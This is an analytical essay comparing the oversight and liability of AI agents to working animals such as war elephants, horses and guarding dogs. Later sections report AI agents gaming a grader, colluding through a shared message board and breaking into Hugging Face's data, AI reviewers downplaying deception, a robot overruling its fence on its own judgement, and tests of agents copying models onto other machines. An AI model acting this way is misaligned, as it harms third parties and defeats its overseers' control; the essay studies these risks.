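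These methods spread because opponents could study a failure and repeat it. An elephant corps that had done well against soldiers who had never seen an elephant could do much worse a generation later, even with the same animals and drivers. The same would apply to an AI agent that people are trying to sabotage. Its failure rate in ordinary use wouldn't show how often it fails once someone has worked out how to make it fail, so a tester should also count failures when skilled people are trying to cause them.

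### Why commands accepted the risk

A commander didn't need elephants that always obeyed. He needed them to improve his chances overall, including the times when they turned on him. A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when this would be true. Suppose an army has a 50% chance of winning without elephants. With elephants its chance is W if they obey and L if they turn, and the probability that they turn is p. Its overall chance of winning is:

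(1 − p) × W + p × L

| Illustrative case | W, if they obey | L, if they turn | p, chance they turn | Overall chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No elephants | – | – | – | 50% |
| Enemy has never met elephants | 70% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| Enemy has prepared for them | 55% | 20% | 40% | 41% |
| Enemy has prepared, but the elephants and drivers are excellent | 55% | 20% | 10% | 51.5% |

In the first case, the elephants turn on their own army one time in five and are still clearly worth having. They would stop being worth the risk only if they turned more than 40% of the time. Once the enemy has prepared, obedient elephants help less, and the limit falls to about 14%. Using elephants is then a serious mistake unless they are excellently trained, in which case they give a small advantage. The calculation leaves out the price of the elephants, which would make the last case a poor bargain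 for many armies.

A weaker army had more reason to gamble. If it had only a 20% chance of winning without elephants, even a stampede would leave it no worse off in this example. This may partly explain why Hasdrubal put elephants at the front of his line at the Metaurus. The Romans had trapped him there after a night march, and he had given up trying to make camp. Hannibal was in a similar position at Zama. According to Appian, his men were short of water and sleep, and he judged that fighting was better than staying put or retreating.

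Commanders also competed with one another. Alexander's successors fought over his 200 elephants and then looked for more. Seleucus, who had fought Indian elephants at the Hydaspes, later obtained 500 from Chandragupta as part of a peace settlement. He wanted them even though he had seen what could go wrong, which is better evidence of their value than a speech that Curtius wrote for Alexander. But a ruler may acquire a weapon partly because his rivals have it. Seleucus and Ptolemy were experienced generals, and both collected elephants because they thought them useful, but they might still have preferred a world with fewer war elephants.

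The soldiers near the elephants had no part in this calculation. A king might be satisfied with a 60% chance of victory, but the infantry behind his elephants would be the first to die if the animals turned round. The people who gained most from taking the risk were often far from the danger, although Porus rode an elephant himself at the Hydaspes and kept fighting after much of his army had fled.

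### Why Rome stopped and Indian states did not

The Romans fought both with and against elephants for about two centuries. After Caesar won at Thapsus in 46 BC, they almost entirely stopped using them in war, and they didn't resume even centuries later, when they faced Persian armies with elephants from India. A shortage of elephants can't fully explain the decision, because North African elephants continued to arrive in Rome for public shows.

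The Romans' own explanation was that elephants endangered the army that used them. The Romans also had less to gain from elephants than many of their enemies did. Their heavy infantry was already very effective, and it relied on close order, which a panicking elephant would destroy. By the battle of Thapsus, Roman soldiers had long experience of beating elephants, and Caesar had accustomed his horses to them beforehand. Rome had also defeated the Mediterranean states that kept elephant corps, so it no longer had to match them. The African elephants available to Rome were smaller than Indian ones, and so even less useful.

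Indian states had better elephants and more of them. The animals lived wild in the monsoon forests of the east, and the rich farmland of the Ganges valley could support enormous armies. Indian mahouts had generations of experience, and Trautmann says they were confident of controlling even aggressive males in most circumstances. Indian armies also used elephants for jobs such as breaking down fortifications, where a rampage would do more damage to the enemy's walls than to friendly infantry. According to ACOUP, Indian nobles fought from elephants' backs, which gave the animals a social importance they never had in Rome.

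The two decisions are compatible, because the same animal can be a bad risk for an army with strong infantry, few elephants and prepared enemies, and a good one for an army with experienced drivers and plenty of wild elephants to replace its losses. Indian success doesn't prove that the drivers had solved the problem of panic, since a state with thousands of elephants could lose some of them and still benefit from using the rest. Over time, though, firearms made elephants less useful in battle in India as well. Trautmann describes how the spread of gunpowder pushed them from the centre of the battlefield to its margins.

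## What handlers and owners can answer for

Few working animals had to face javelins, and people accepted horses and dogs on easier terms than war elephants. The terms were that a skilled person directed the animal and someone with money answered for any damage. Several writers on AI think the same two conditions would make an autonomous machine acceptable. The domestication argument also relies on them, because it leaves all the responsibility with humans. A handler can prevent harm only while he knows what is happening and has time to act. An owner can pay for harm afterward, if he has the money and if money can repair it.

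### Tight and loose reins

In the late twentieth century, aircraft engineers automated the cockpit one device at a time, until pilots spent much of a flight supervising equipment, often unable to tell what it was doing. A pilot who has only been watching is also badly prepared to take over, and may have to do so at the hardest moment of the flight. In *The H-Metaphor as a Guideline for Vehicle Automation and Interaction*, Flemisch, Adams and colleagues (2003) proposed the horse as a better model for automated aircraft and cars. The H stands for horse and for haptic, meaning by touch.

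One paper describes a cyclist who is late for an appointment and has to cross a crowded park. He can't steer and read his map at the same time, so he keeps stopping. A mounted policeman in the same park can look wherever he likes, because his horse avoids trees and people by itself.

On a tight rein, the rider directs the horse's movements closely, as in dressage. On a loose rein, the horse picks its own path while the rider does something else, such as roping cattle. There may be many positions in between, and the rider can tighten the rein whenever he needs to. Even on a loose rein, he feels through the saddle what the horse is doing and notices if it slows because it is unsure of the way. Flemisch and colleagues imagined a vehicle with a control stick that pushes back against the driver's hand. The driver would feel where the vehicle was heading and could take over by gripping harder.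 If the driver collapsed, the vehicle would bring itself to a safe state.

A driver who shares the steering with the machine never hands over completely, as they would with an ordinary autopilot that is either on or off. The driver therefore has less to catch up on when something goes wrong, but this doesn't help much if they have stopped paying attention. At 30 metres per second, a driver who needs five seconds to notice a problem and take hold of the wheel travels 150 metres in that time.

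Flemisch and colleagues admit that riding takes substantial training and that horses need watching even on routine trips. Horses live in hierarchies, and a horse that judges a hesitant rider to rank below it may act on its own, particularly in danger. The same reins therefore give different riders different amounts of control, just as some detection dogs worked well for one handler and badly for another.

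Horses also avoid obstacles less dependably than the scene in the park suggests. According to the judgment in *Mirvahedy v Henley*, an English case about a road crash, badly frightened horses flee regardless of obstacles and may keep running long after they stop detecting the threat. A loose rein is safe only if the horse stays calm or the rider can feel the panic coming. In a vehicle built on the same principle, the worst fault would disable obstacle avoidance without changing how the stick felt.

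### Dogs left alone with a flock

A livestock guarding dog often has no handler with it at all. Farmers typically put a puppy with the sheep at about eight weeks old so that it bonds with them. As an adult it stays with the flock and drives off predators. About 300 of these dogs work in Switzerland, independently and by instinct, according to Herdenschutz Schweiz's *Safe Encounters with livestock guardian dogs*. Conservation Evidence's *Use guardian animals (e.g. dogs, llamas, donkeys) bonded to livestock* summarises twelve studies of guarding animals, including these:

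| Place | What the researchers measured | Without dogs | With dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, 36 ranches | Share of sheep lost to coyotes each year | 6% | 0.4% |
| Colorado, open range | Share of lambs lost to coyotes | 16% (postal replies), 3% (telephone replies) | 1.2% |
| Laikipia, Kenya | Cattle killed per month at night enclosures | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Queensland, one ranch | Share of sheep that died each year, from any cause | 7–15% | 4–7% |
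| Cameroon, nomadic herders | Animals lost to carnivores each year | 10 | 6 |
| Cameroon, settled herders | Animals lost to carnivores each year | 4 | 5 (not a significant difference) |

The Queensland ranch is the best example of dogs working without supervision. Its 24 Maremma sheepdogs guarded flocks on 47,000 hectares in groups of one to four and ate from automatic feeders. But the ranch also poisoned and shot wild dogs, so the sheepdogs weren't solely responsible for protecting the flocks.

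Most of the other figures come from farmers' own reports. Farmers may be most likely to get a dog after an unusually bad year, and their losses would probably have fallen the next year even without one. In the Colorado survey, farmers without dogs who replied by post reported losing 16% of their lambs, but those the researchers had to telephone reported losing only 3%, which didn't differ significantly from the farms with dogs. Farmers with heavy losses may have been keener to fill in the form. The Conversation's *Guardian dogs, fencing and fladry protect livestock from carnivores* reports that rigorous experiments on protecting livestock are scarce everywhere and that their results are mixed. One randomised trial, in Michigan, tested dogs on the easier task of keeping deer away from cattle. Deer came within five metres of the cattle three times in the guarded pastures and 79 times in the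 others.

Even so, the dogs probably prevent many losses, since the larger effects appear on several continents. But only 17 of 34 puppies in Slovakia settled in with their flocks during the first full grazing season, and only 11 of 37 in Argentina became successful guards.

The dogs also do harm that their owners didn't ask for. In Namibia, the share of farmers who killed predators fell from 31% to 18% in the year after they got a dog. Yet the number of jackals killed per farm doubled, from 1.7 to 3.4, because the dogs were killing them too. Researchers elsewhere have recorded guarding dogs affecting 80 wild species, 78% of which weren't the predators the farmers were worried about. In the studies that counted, about a third of the dogs chased or confronted wildlife without killing it, and fewer than a tenth killed any. The true figures may be higher, because farmers seldom see what their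 dogs do on the pasture.

Whether people can live with guarding dogs depends heavily on where the dogs work. Potet (2021) notes that in Australia, southern Africa and the United States they work on huge pastures where they rarely meet a stranger. French pastures are smaller, and hikers, cyclists and hunters cross them. In The Connexion's *Walker viciously attacked by sheep guard dogs on hiking path*, a rescuer said that dogs had attacked a man for an hour. They were still hostile when the helicopter arrived. The man survived with severe injuries and filed a complaint against the dogs' owner.

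A dog that treats every stranger as a threat may cause no trouble for years on a Queensland ranch and then bite somebody in its first week in the Alps. On the ranch it rarely meets strangers, so people are safe even without a handler there. An unsupervised agent's good record in such a place is therefore weak evidence that it can do without supervision in a crowded one.

### Refusing an unsafe command

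A guide dog's handler is always present but can't see the traffic. Trainers therefore teach the dog to disobey. If the handler tells it to go forward and a car is coming, it stays where it is. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, wants AI systems to do something similar, and uses a model with five steps that she had developed earlier with Peter Stone:

1. The agent keeps a standing goal, such as the handler's safety.
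2. It works out what the handler wants at the moment, such as crossing the road.
3. It infers how the handler plans to do this.
4. It checks whether the plan conflicts with either goal.
5. If there is a conflict, it suggests another plan, asks a question or, if necessary, refuses.

A guide robot might do more than reject one bad command. If the next turn is safe but the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage, the robot might suggest a different street.

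The agent is never certain that a command is dangerous, so it needs a threshold for refusing. Let p be the probability of danger given what it perceives, H the harm if it obeys and the danger is real, and C the cost of refusing a command that was safe. Refusing is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when

p > C / (C + H)

If being hit by a car is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary wait at the kerb, the dog should refuse whenever the chance of danger exceeds about 0.1%. If the harm is only four times as bad as the delay, the threshold rises to 20%. Guide dogs are a persuasive example because refusing does very little harm and obeying could kill the handler. The case is less clear for another of Mirsky's examples, a surgical robot that pauses a surgeon's stitching when it detects unexpected bleeding, because a pause can itself hurt the patient.

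*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (2026) treats the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the human moves first and a follower that knows more about the hazards responds. The follower can disobey harmful commands without having the final say over every action if there is a safe path to the goal, and it can still prevent harm if there isn't one. The paper acknowledges, though, that real hazards change from moment to moment and that real AI systems make mistakes.

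Mirsky also ranks disobedience by how much autonomy the agent has, on a scale from zero to five. A guide dog that refuses to cross is at level two, and one that pulls its handler around an obstacle is at level three. At level four, a warehouse robot might break through its fence to carry explosives away from a fire. At level five, an agent would reject its whole mission. Mirsky thinks AI systems can't yet deliberate well enough for the top two levels.

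Her examples get less reassuring as they go up the scale. A dog that wrongly refuses to move leaves its handler on the pavement, where he can ask a passer-by for help. A robot that wrongly breaks its fence has left the area where people knew it was safe. The fence was there in case the robot's judgement failed, so it can't serve that purpose if the robot may overrule it on its own judgement. One possible rule would let an agent refuse to start something but never refuse to stop. This would preserve much of the agent's corrigibility, but stopping would sometimes be the wrong choice, for example halfway across a road.

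Mirsky proposes that researchers begin with agents that fully share their users' goals, define clearly where the agents may act alone, and leave ultimate control with the human designers. Assuming shared goals is sensible in a study of guide robots, but much of the disagreement between AI optimists and pessimists is about whether AI systems share people's goals. She also notes that a user can sometimes get a language model to ignore its safety rules by presenting a harmful request as fiction. If a model is able to disobey, a user could persuade it that its own safeguards are the commands it should disobey, so she calls for a second layer of protection around that ability.

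### Mahouts for weapons

Autonomous weapons need supervision under much worse conditions. Feldman and colleagues propose giving them expert operators modelled on mahouts. They credit Pyrrhus with separating the mahout, who drove the elephant, from the soldiers who fought from a tower on its back. In their scheme, a soldier directs the mission while the operators monitor the AI models inside the weapons, including the activity of the neural networks. When a model performs badly, an operator replaces it with one that has a different design or training. Having several models also means that an enemy who learns to fool one can't necessarily fool the others.

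One of their historical examples shows how much a good handler can do. In 1023, saboteurs drugged the water of elephants belonging to Mahmud of Ghazni, and the animals rampaged through his camp. Mahmud ordered his men to kill the elephants, but the mahouts regained enough control to lead them into the forest, where they could recover.

Those mahouts were close to their elephants. Feldman and colleagues also compare a swarm of drones that loses contact with its operators to elephants that lost their mahouts, had no room to move and lashed out in all directions. They place this scene in Alexander's battle against Darius in 331 BC, though it closely resembles Arrian's account of the Hydaspes. The comparison holds either way, and it illustrates the scheme's main difficulty, that operators would be far away and might have many weapons each.

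Each elephant had its own mahout, but one operator may be responsible for many weapons. Suppose each weapon needs two minutes of the operator's attention twice an hour. Ten weapons would take 40 minutes of every hour, which one operator may just manage, but twenty would take 80. Even ten may be too many, because jamming or a new enemy tactic would affect many weapons at once. If all ten need attention at the same moment, the last one waits 18 minutes.

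Feldman and colleagues plan for lost contact between the weapon and its human operators. While communications work, a second AI system learns by watching the operators. If the enemy jams the signal, this "mechanical mahout" takes over and supervises the weapon as the operators would have. If the mahout begins to drift from its instructions, or has run too long without a human, conventional software with fixed rules takes control and may withdraw the weapon from the battle.

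The mechanical mahout is the least convincing part. It learns from situations that human operators have already handled, but people will need it most when the enemy does something new. A surprise that makes the weapon it supervises fail may also make the mahout fail. The fixed rules are more promising because software can measure how long a weapon has been out of contact without having to recognise a school or a surrendering soldier. Withdrawing a drone is also usually safe, and has a precedent at Zama, where some drivers took their wounded elephants out of the fighting. But an enemy who knows the rule could jam the signal to send the drones home, and a commander who is losing would be tempted to lengthen the time limit.

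Feldman and colleagues also cite the old legal rule that an owner or handler is liable for harm done by an animal known to be dangerous. They take this as a sign that people have long understood how to keep such animals under appropriate control. The rule is poor evidence of that, because it determines who is liable when control fails.

### Paying for a known danger

The rule's Latin name is *scienter*, meaning "knowingly". Under an 1891 case quoted in the Colorado Judicial Branch's notes to its jury instructions, a victim had to prove that the dog was vicious, that its owner knew it, and that it injured the victim through no fault of the victim's own. Later courts took this to mean that keeping an animal with known dangerous tendencies is negligent in itself, so an owner couldn't escape liability by showing that he had used a good chain.

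The scienter rule protects a dog's second victim better than its first, because an owner who had no reason to think the dog would bite doesn't have to pay for the first bite unless he was careless in some other way. The rule also rewards ignorance, since an owner who avoids finding out about his dog's temper is harder to sue, although courts may ask what he should have known.

The law is stricter for wild species. Under the UK's Animals Act 1971, a species is dangerous if it isn't commonly domesticated in the British Islands and its adults are likely either to cause severe damage unless restrained or to cause severe damage if they cause any. Anyone who keeps such an animal is strictly liable, which means they must pay for the damage it causes even if they weren't at fault. Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* explains that it doesn't matter how carefully the keeper confined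 the animal, or whether he realised it was dangerous.

Horses and dogs aren't dangerous species, so section 2(2) of the Act sets three conditions for strict liability:

- The animal was likely to cause this kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
- This was due to a characteristic that such animals don't normally have, or normally have only "at particular times or in particular circumstances".
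- The keeper knew about the characteristic.

The second condition was the central issue in *Mirvahedy*. On an August night in 1996, something frightened a horse and two ponies in a field in Devon. Nobody found out what it was. The animals broke through an electric fence and a wooden barrier, then ran 300 yards up a track and almost a mile along a minor road to a busy dual carriageway. Hossein Mirvahedy's car hit the horse there, and he was seriously injured.

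Mr Mirvahedy first argued that the owners, Dr and Mrs Henley, had fenced the field badly. The trial judge rejected this, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2001). He preferred the evidence of the Henleys' expert and found the fence adequate for normally docile horses. So the Henleys hadn't been negligent, and the remaining question was whether they had to pay anyway.

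Bolting is normal for a horse only when it is frightened. On one reading of the Act, the keeper is liable because bolting is a characteristic that appears only in particular circumstances. On the other, the keeper isn't liable because a horse that bolts in fright is behaving as any normal horse would. In 2003 the House of Lords chose the first reading by three votes to two, so Mirvahedy won.

The majority knew how broadly this applied. *Bodey v Hall*, a later case, quotes Lord Nicholls's remark that, if bolting counts, it is hard to think of dangerous behaviour that wouldn't count. He did find one limit, and in *Mirvahedy v Henley and another* he gives the example of a cow that stumbles and falls on somebody. Cows are always heavy, so their weight isn't a characteristic that appears only in particular circumstances, and the keeper may escape strict liability.

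The keeper can also be liable without knowing anything bad about the individual animal. Thompsons' *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act* reports a Court of Appeal ruling that it is enough to know that horses in general tend to behave this way, and almost everyone who keeps a horse knows that.

When neither a horse's owner nor the driver who hits it did anything wrong, one of them still has to bear the cost, so charging the owner is less unfair than it may seem. Strict liability can also affect who keeps a horse, and where. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a horse in a field near a main road has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a crash that costs £1 million, so the expected damage is £100 a year. Keeping the horse there rather than somewhere quieter is worth £80 a year to its owner. Under a negligence rule, an owner with a good fence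 pays nothing and leaves the horse where it is. Under strict liability, he would have to pay about £100 a year for insurance, which is more than the field is worth to him, so he moves the horse.

Judges have nevertheless complained about section 2 for decades, and one called its drafting grotesque. Mulheron's *Liability for Animals* lists 2007 and 2008 bills to amend the Act and a 2009 government consultation, none of which led to reform. Claims under the Act can still fail. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) describes a rider who fell when a horse swerved on a training gallop. The judge found only that the horse had seen or heard something, or thought it had, and the rider lost.

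Legislators sometimes relax liability for working animals because the work is useful. Colorado makes a dog's owner strictly liable for serious injuries, with six exemptions, including one for working dogs. The Colorado Supreme Court interpreted that exemption in *Robinson v. Legro* (2014), after two dogs guarding sheep on federal land bit a cyclist. It held that the exemption covers bites on the owner's property and bites by a dog working under its owner's control. Lexis Legal News (2016) reports that an appeal panel later found that the trial court had wrongly applied the exemption to these dogs. A guarding dog is useful largely because it works without its owner, which makes it hard for the owner to claim that the dog was under control.

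### Banning a breed

Some governments have banned whole breeds instead of waiting for individual dogs to bite, but the evidence that this reduces bites is mixed. In a 2018 study of hospital-treated bites in Odense, Denmark, Nilson and colleagues found no clear effect from a national ban. Raghavan and colleagues found in 2013 that hospital admissions for dog bites fell in Winnipeg after it banned pit bulls, compared with Brandon, a nearby city without a ban. Neither study was an experiment, so other differences between places and years could have affected the results.

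Banning a breed probably wouldn't reduce bites by much. If the breed accounts for 10% of bites, even a perfectly enforced ban can't prevent more than 10%. It will prevent fewer if the same owners buy other large dogs and treat them the same way. Breed also predicts an individual dog's behaviour poorly, so a ban removes many gentle dogs and leaves many dangerous ones. A ban might still be worthwhile if it prevented fatal attacks, but these are so rare that a single city would have to wait many years to find out.

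Regulators who wanted to ban a type of AI system would have similar trouble. A ban on a named model would do little if customers could move to another with the same faults. It would make more sense to restrict systems by what they can do and how badly they can fail, provided someone can measure both before release.

### Animal rules for machines

Schaerer, Kelley and Nicolescu proposed in 2009 that the law should treat robots as it treats animals. In a 2010 paper, they and a colleague distinguished dangerous robots from safe ones and suggested banning or restricting the dangerous ones, as with dangerous dogs. Darling later drew on animals for the same purpose. *Robotics Through Science Fiction* (2022) compares her book with S. B. Divya's novel *Machinehood*, which uses the same idea, and notes an advantage of the approach, which is that it avoids arguments about exactly how autonomous a robot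 is. Courts did not have to decide whether a dog had free will to make its owner pay.

The philosopher John Sullins thinks a robot can bear part of the moral responsibility for what it does. An essay from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute answers him with Johnson and Verdicchio's objection that machines are entirely human creations. The worry is that blaming the machine would let its makers escape blame. This is a good reply to Sullins but a weak one to anybody who wants to borrow animal law, because animal law makes the keeper liable and doesn't reduce the damages the Henleys owe on the grounds that the horse was partly to blame.

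Other critics think strict liability would be too harsh. According to The Regulatory Review's *Robots Are People Too…Maybe* (2019), the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone would make liability depend on what the maker could have foreseen. His example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that began posting abuse after users taught it to. He grants that strict liability would encourage the greatest caution, but objects that the law rarely holds people responsible for what they can't foresee.

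How much Cofone's rule differs from animal law depends on how precisely the maker has to foresee the harm. Nobody could have predicted what would frighten the horses in *Mirvahedy*, but anyone who keeps horses knows that frightened ones bolt. Microsoft couldn't have predicted Tay's particular insults, but it could have expected strangers to try to teach Tay some. If such general knowledge is enough, Cofone's rule would cover many of the same cases as *Mirvahedy*. If a maker has to foresee the specific failure, victims will often lose, particularly when the system causes harm in a new way.

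Animal law fits AI less well in deciding who the keeper is. A breeder who sells a puppy usually has no further control over it, so the law holds the dog's keeper responsible. The company that trains an AI model may keep running it on its own computers and changing it for years after a customer starts using it, while the customer chooses the task and decides what the agent can access. If only the customer has to pay for harm, the company has too little reason to fix faults that it alone can fix. Making only the company pay gives the customer little reason to keep an unreliable agent out of sensitive systems such as payroll.

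The test for a dangerous species would also work oddly for AI, because it depends partly on custom. A species commonly domesticated in Britain doesn't count as a dangerous species, whatever damage it can do. A similar test for AI would relax the rules for a risky type of agent once enough businesses had adopted it, even if it hadn't become any safer.

Whoever is liable also has to be able to pay. Robohub's *Law-abiding robots* discusses an earlier proposal for compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, and warns that it would shift much of the responsibility to insurers, who were already worried about the correlated risks of autonomous cars. Insurance for horses works because horses in different places rarely bolt at the same time, so many small premiums cover a few crashes. A fault in software that runs a million cars could cause thousands of crashes in a day. Liability for damage beyond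 what the company and its insurers own does not deter them further, because they would already be bankrupt.

The European Union has based its rules on product law instead. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. If a defect injures somebody, damages their property or destroys their data, the manufacturer must pay even without proof of negligence. This includes defects caused by updates or by what the system learns after the sale, as long as these remain within the manufacturer's control. When the technology is too complicated for a victim to prove a defect, a court can presume one if the victim shows that it is likely. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose records an AI agent has wiped needs another legal basis. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, so the older rules still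 apply in October 2026. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims about AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

In one respect the directive is less strict with makers than the Animals Act is with keepers of horses. Mirvahedy won even though the horse was normal and behaved as frightened horses do. Someone harmed by an AI agent has to persuade a court that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the company can reply that all such agents sometimes behave this way. Unless a member state has chosen otherwise, the company can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, a defence that the keeper of a tiger does not have.

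## What AI has that no working animal had

AI agents are often copies of one program and may all go wrong together, whereas horses in different fields rarely bolt on the same day. Software can also multiply faster than any animal, and AI agents already do some jobs better than the people who supervise them. If these differences are large enough, the animal record is a poor guide to AI. But developers can inspect, copy and restore an AI system in ways that no keeper could with an animal.

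### Deaths from horse kicks

In 1898 the statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz used deaths from horse kicks in the Prussian army to show that even rare accidents follow a regular pattern. *LaTeX source for Bortkiewicz on horse-kicks* reproduces his table with a translation. The table covers 14 army corps from 1875 to 1894 and includes all military personnel, although people often describe the dead as cavalrymen.

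Bortkiewicz left out four corps that were unusually composed, such as one with 30 cavalry squadrons instead of the normal 20. The other ten corps, over 20 years, gave him 200 corps-years with 122 deaths, an average of 0.61. If the deaths were independent of one another and the risk stayed the same, the chance of exactly k deaths in a corps-year would follow the Poisson distribution:

P(k) = e^(−0.61) × 0.61^k / k!

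For k = 0 this gives 0.543, so about 108.7 of the 200 corps-years should have had no deaths. The actual number was 109.

| Deaths in one corps in one year | Corps-years observed | Corps-years expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 108.7 |
| 1 | 65 | 66.3 |
| 2 | 22 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 5 or more | 0 | 0.1 |

(The printed table has 66.8 and 0.5 as the expected figures for one and four deaths. These are probably slips, since its column adds up to more than 200.)

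In a Poisson distribution, the variance, which measures how widely the counts spread around their average, equals the average. Here both are about 0.61. If horses had killed men only in stampedes, five at a time, with the same average, the variance would have been about 3, and about 177 of the 200 corps-years would have had no deaths.

The close fit doesn't prove that the deaths were completely independent. If some years were bad throughout the army, the yearly totals would vary more than chance predicts. The ten corps together had between 2 and 12 deaths a year, with an average of 6.1 and a variance of 8.1. That is slightly more variation than expected, but chance alone would produce at least that much about one time in six. The XIV Corps had 24 deaths, twice its share, so the risk probably wasn't the same everywhere. Still, there is no sign in the data of a cause that made horses kick more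 all over Prussia at the same time, and even the worst year had only about twice the average number of deaths.

Each horse was a separate animal with its own temper, and a kick in one stable couldn't provoke a horse in a barracks hundreds of kilometres away. Panic could spread among elephants, but only among those close enough to hear or see it.

Horses did occasionally fail together. In the autumn of 1872, influenza spread through the horses of North America and left many cities with hardly any transport for a time. When a great fire broke out in Boston that November, firemen had to pull their engines by hand. But a sick horse stops working, whereas AI agents with a shared fault may keep working capably at the wrong thing.

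### When copies fail together

Suppose a company runs 1,000 AI agents, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, the company will see about one failure a day, and ten or more on the same day only about once in nine million days. Now suppose the agents are identical and all receive the same inputs, so either all of them fail or none do. The average is still one failure a day, but the variance in daily failures rises from about 1 to about 999, because on one day in 1,000 the company loses control of all 1,000 agents.

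Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. They work on different tasks, and because they produce text partly by chance, two copies can respond differently to the same message. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best evidence so far of how closely their behaviour can be linked. OpenAI gave three outside researchers, two from the testing organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, access to its records of the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

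On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each was supposed to work alone. Many tasks were accidentally made impossible to solve in the permitted way, and the test's designers put the share at 30 to 40%. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

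Many of the agents wanted to fool the program that graded them, and thought that data held by Hugging Face might show how it worked. On 11 July one agent found a way to access the company's data. After another agent confirmed that the method worked, hundreds stopped what they were doing and joined in, and by that afternoon about 700 were taking part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined quickly.

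Tens of thousands of agents never found the board, and those that did usually had impossible tasks, so the 700 of 1,200 that joined an attack don't show that an AI agent has a 58% chance of joining one. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a single research model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. They had similar tasks, faced the same obstacle and read the same messages, so the 700 cases shouldn't be counted as separate failures the way horse kicks could be.

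The agents may have joined because they shared a disposition, because they influenced one another, or both. About 5% were copies of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that an agent didn't have to be a copy of the main model to join. But the same company trained both models, so they may have had similar dispositions. To separate the two explanations, researchers could run copies of one model on the same tasks with and without the messages.

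The agents' influence on one another went well beyond the spread of panic through a herd. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent roughly 10% of all work assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that could be traced back to the coordinator. Some agents ran experiments likely to ruin their own chance of passing the test so that the others could learn from the result. But the copies didn't all behave alike, and at least one judged the attack malicious and refused to take part.

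Shared faults can also weaken supervision. Wijk and colleagues had over 1,000 very long transcripts to read, so they gave much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These reviewing agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and one played down a plainly deceptive action. The researchers didn't catch any of the reviewing agents lying, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

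Checking a model with a second copy of itself, like taking a vote among Skinner's pigeons, doesn't protect against a shared mistake. A developer can get more independent checks by using different models, as Feldman and colleagues propose for weapons. But models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so a developer would have to measure how often two models miss the same misbehaviour.

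### Animals that got away

Keepers have often lost control of their animals' reproduction. The best-known case began in Brazil, where European honeybees did poorly in the tropical climate. In the 1950s the geneticist Warwick Kerr imported African queens, hoping to breed a productive and reasonably gentle bee. African bees defend their nests much more fiercely than European ones, so he fitted the hives with screens that kept the queens inside. In 1957 somebody removed the screens, and 26 colonies left with their queens.

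The escaped bees mated with the local ones, and their descendants kept much of the African bees' fierceness. In the late 1980s Mexico and the United States tried to stop them in southern Mexico by trapping and killing swarms, but the bees got through and reached Texas in 1990. They had spread about 7,700 kilometres in a straight line in 33 years, or more than 230 kilometres a year, and nobody ever recaptured the population.

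The escaped bees killed people and livestock, but they didn't ruin beekeeping. Brazilian beekeepers wore thicker clothing, moved their hives further from houses and learned to manage the new bees. Many came to prefer them because they made more honey. In Puerto Rico, where the bees arrived in the 1990s, they became much gentler within a few decades, possibly because people on the crowded island destroyed the fiercest colonies. People can therefore continue to select animals after an escape, though much less precisely than a breeder can.

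Larger animals spread more slowly, but they can be just as hard to recapture. The United States has several million feral pigs, which descend from domesticated pigs and, in many cases, also from wild boar. About 73,000 wild horses and burros live on federal land, nearly three times the government's target, even though it has rounded up tens of thousands. A trainer can still tame a captured mustang, because generations in the wild haven't undone all the effects of breeding.

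Whether removal works depends on how fast the population grows. If it multiplies by g each year, people must remove a share of 1 − 1/g each year to keep it level. Horse herds can grow by 20% a year, so g is 1.2 and the share is about 17%. The share would be 50% for a pig population that doubles in a year and 80% for an insect population that multiplies fivefold. Complete removal is realistic mainly where no new animals can arrive. On Santa Cruz Island in California, hunters divided the land with fences and killed the entire population of about 5,000 pigs in little more than a year.

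### Software that copies itself

Working animals could multiply only by breeding, but an AI model is a file and can be copied. To spread without permission, though, an AI agent would have to get control of a suitable computer, move a very large file there, start the program and avoid discovery. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the separate skills this requires, such as buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

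The tasks were simplified, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. The models did best at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep their access to it. The figures are also more than a year old.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, tested the whole sequence with newer models by telling an agent to break into a computer on a closed test network and set up a working copy of a model there. Qwen models, whose internal numbers are public, copied themselves. Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models copied a Qwen model, because they themselves run only on company servers.

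| Model doing the copying | Successful runs, leaving out refusals | What it copied |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | A Qwen model |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | A Qwen model |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | A Qwen model |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | A Qwen model |
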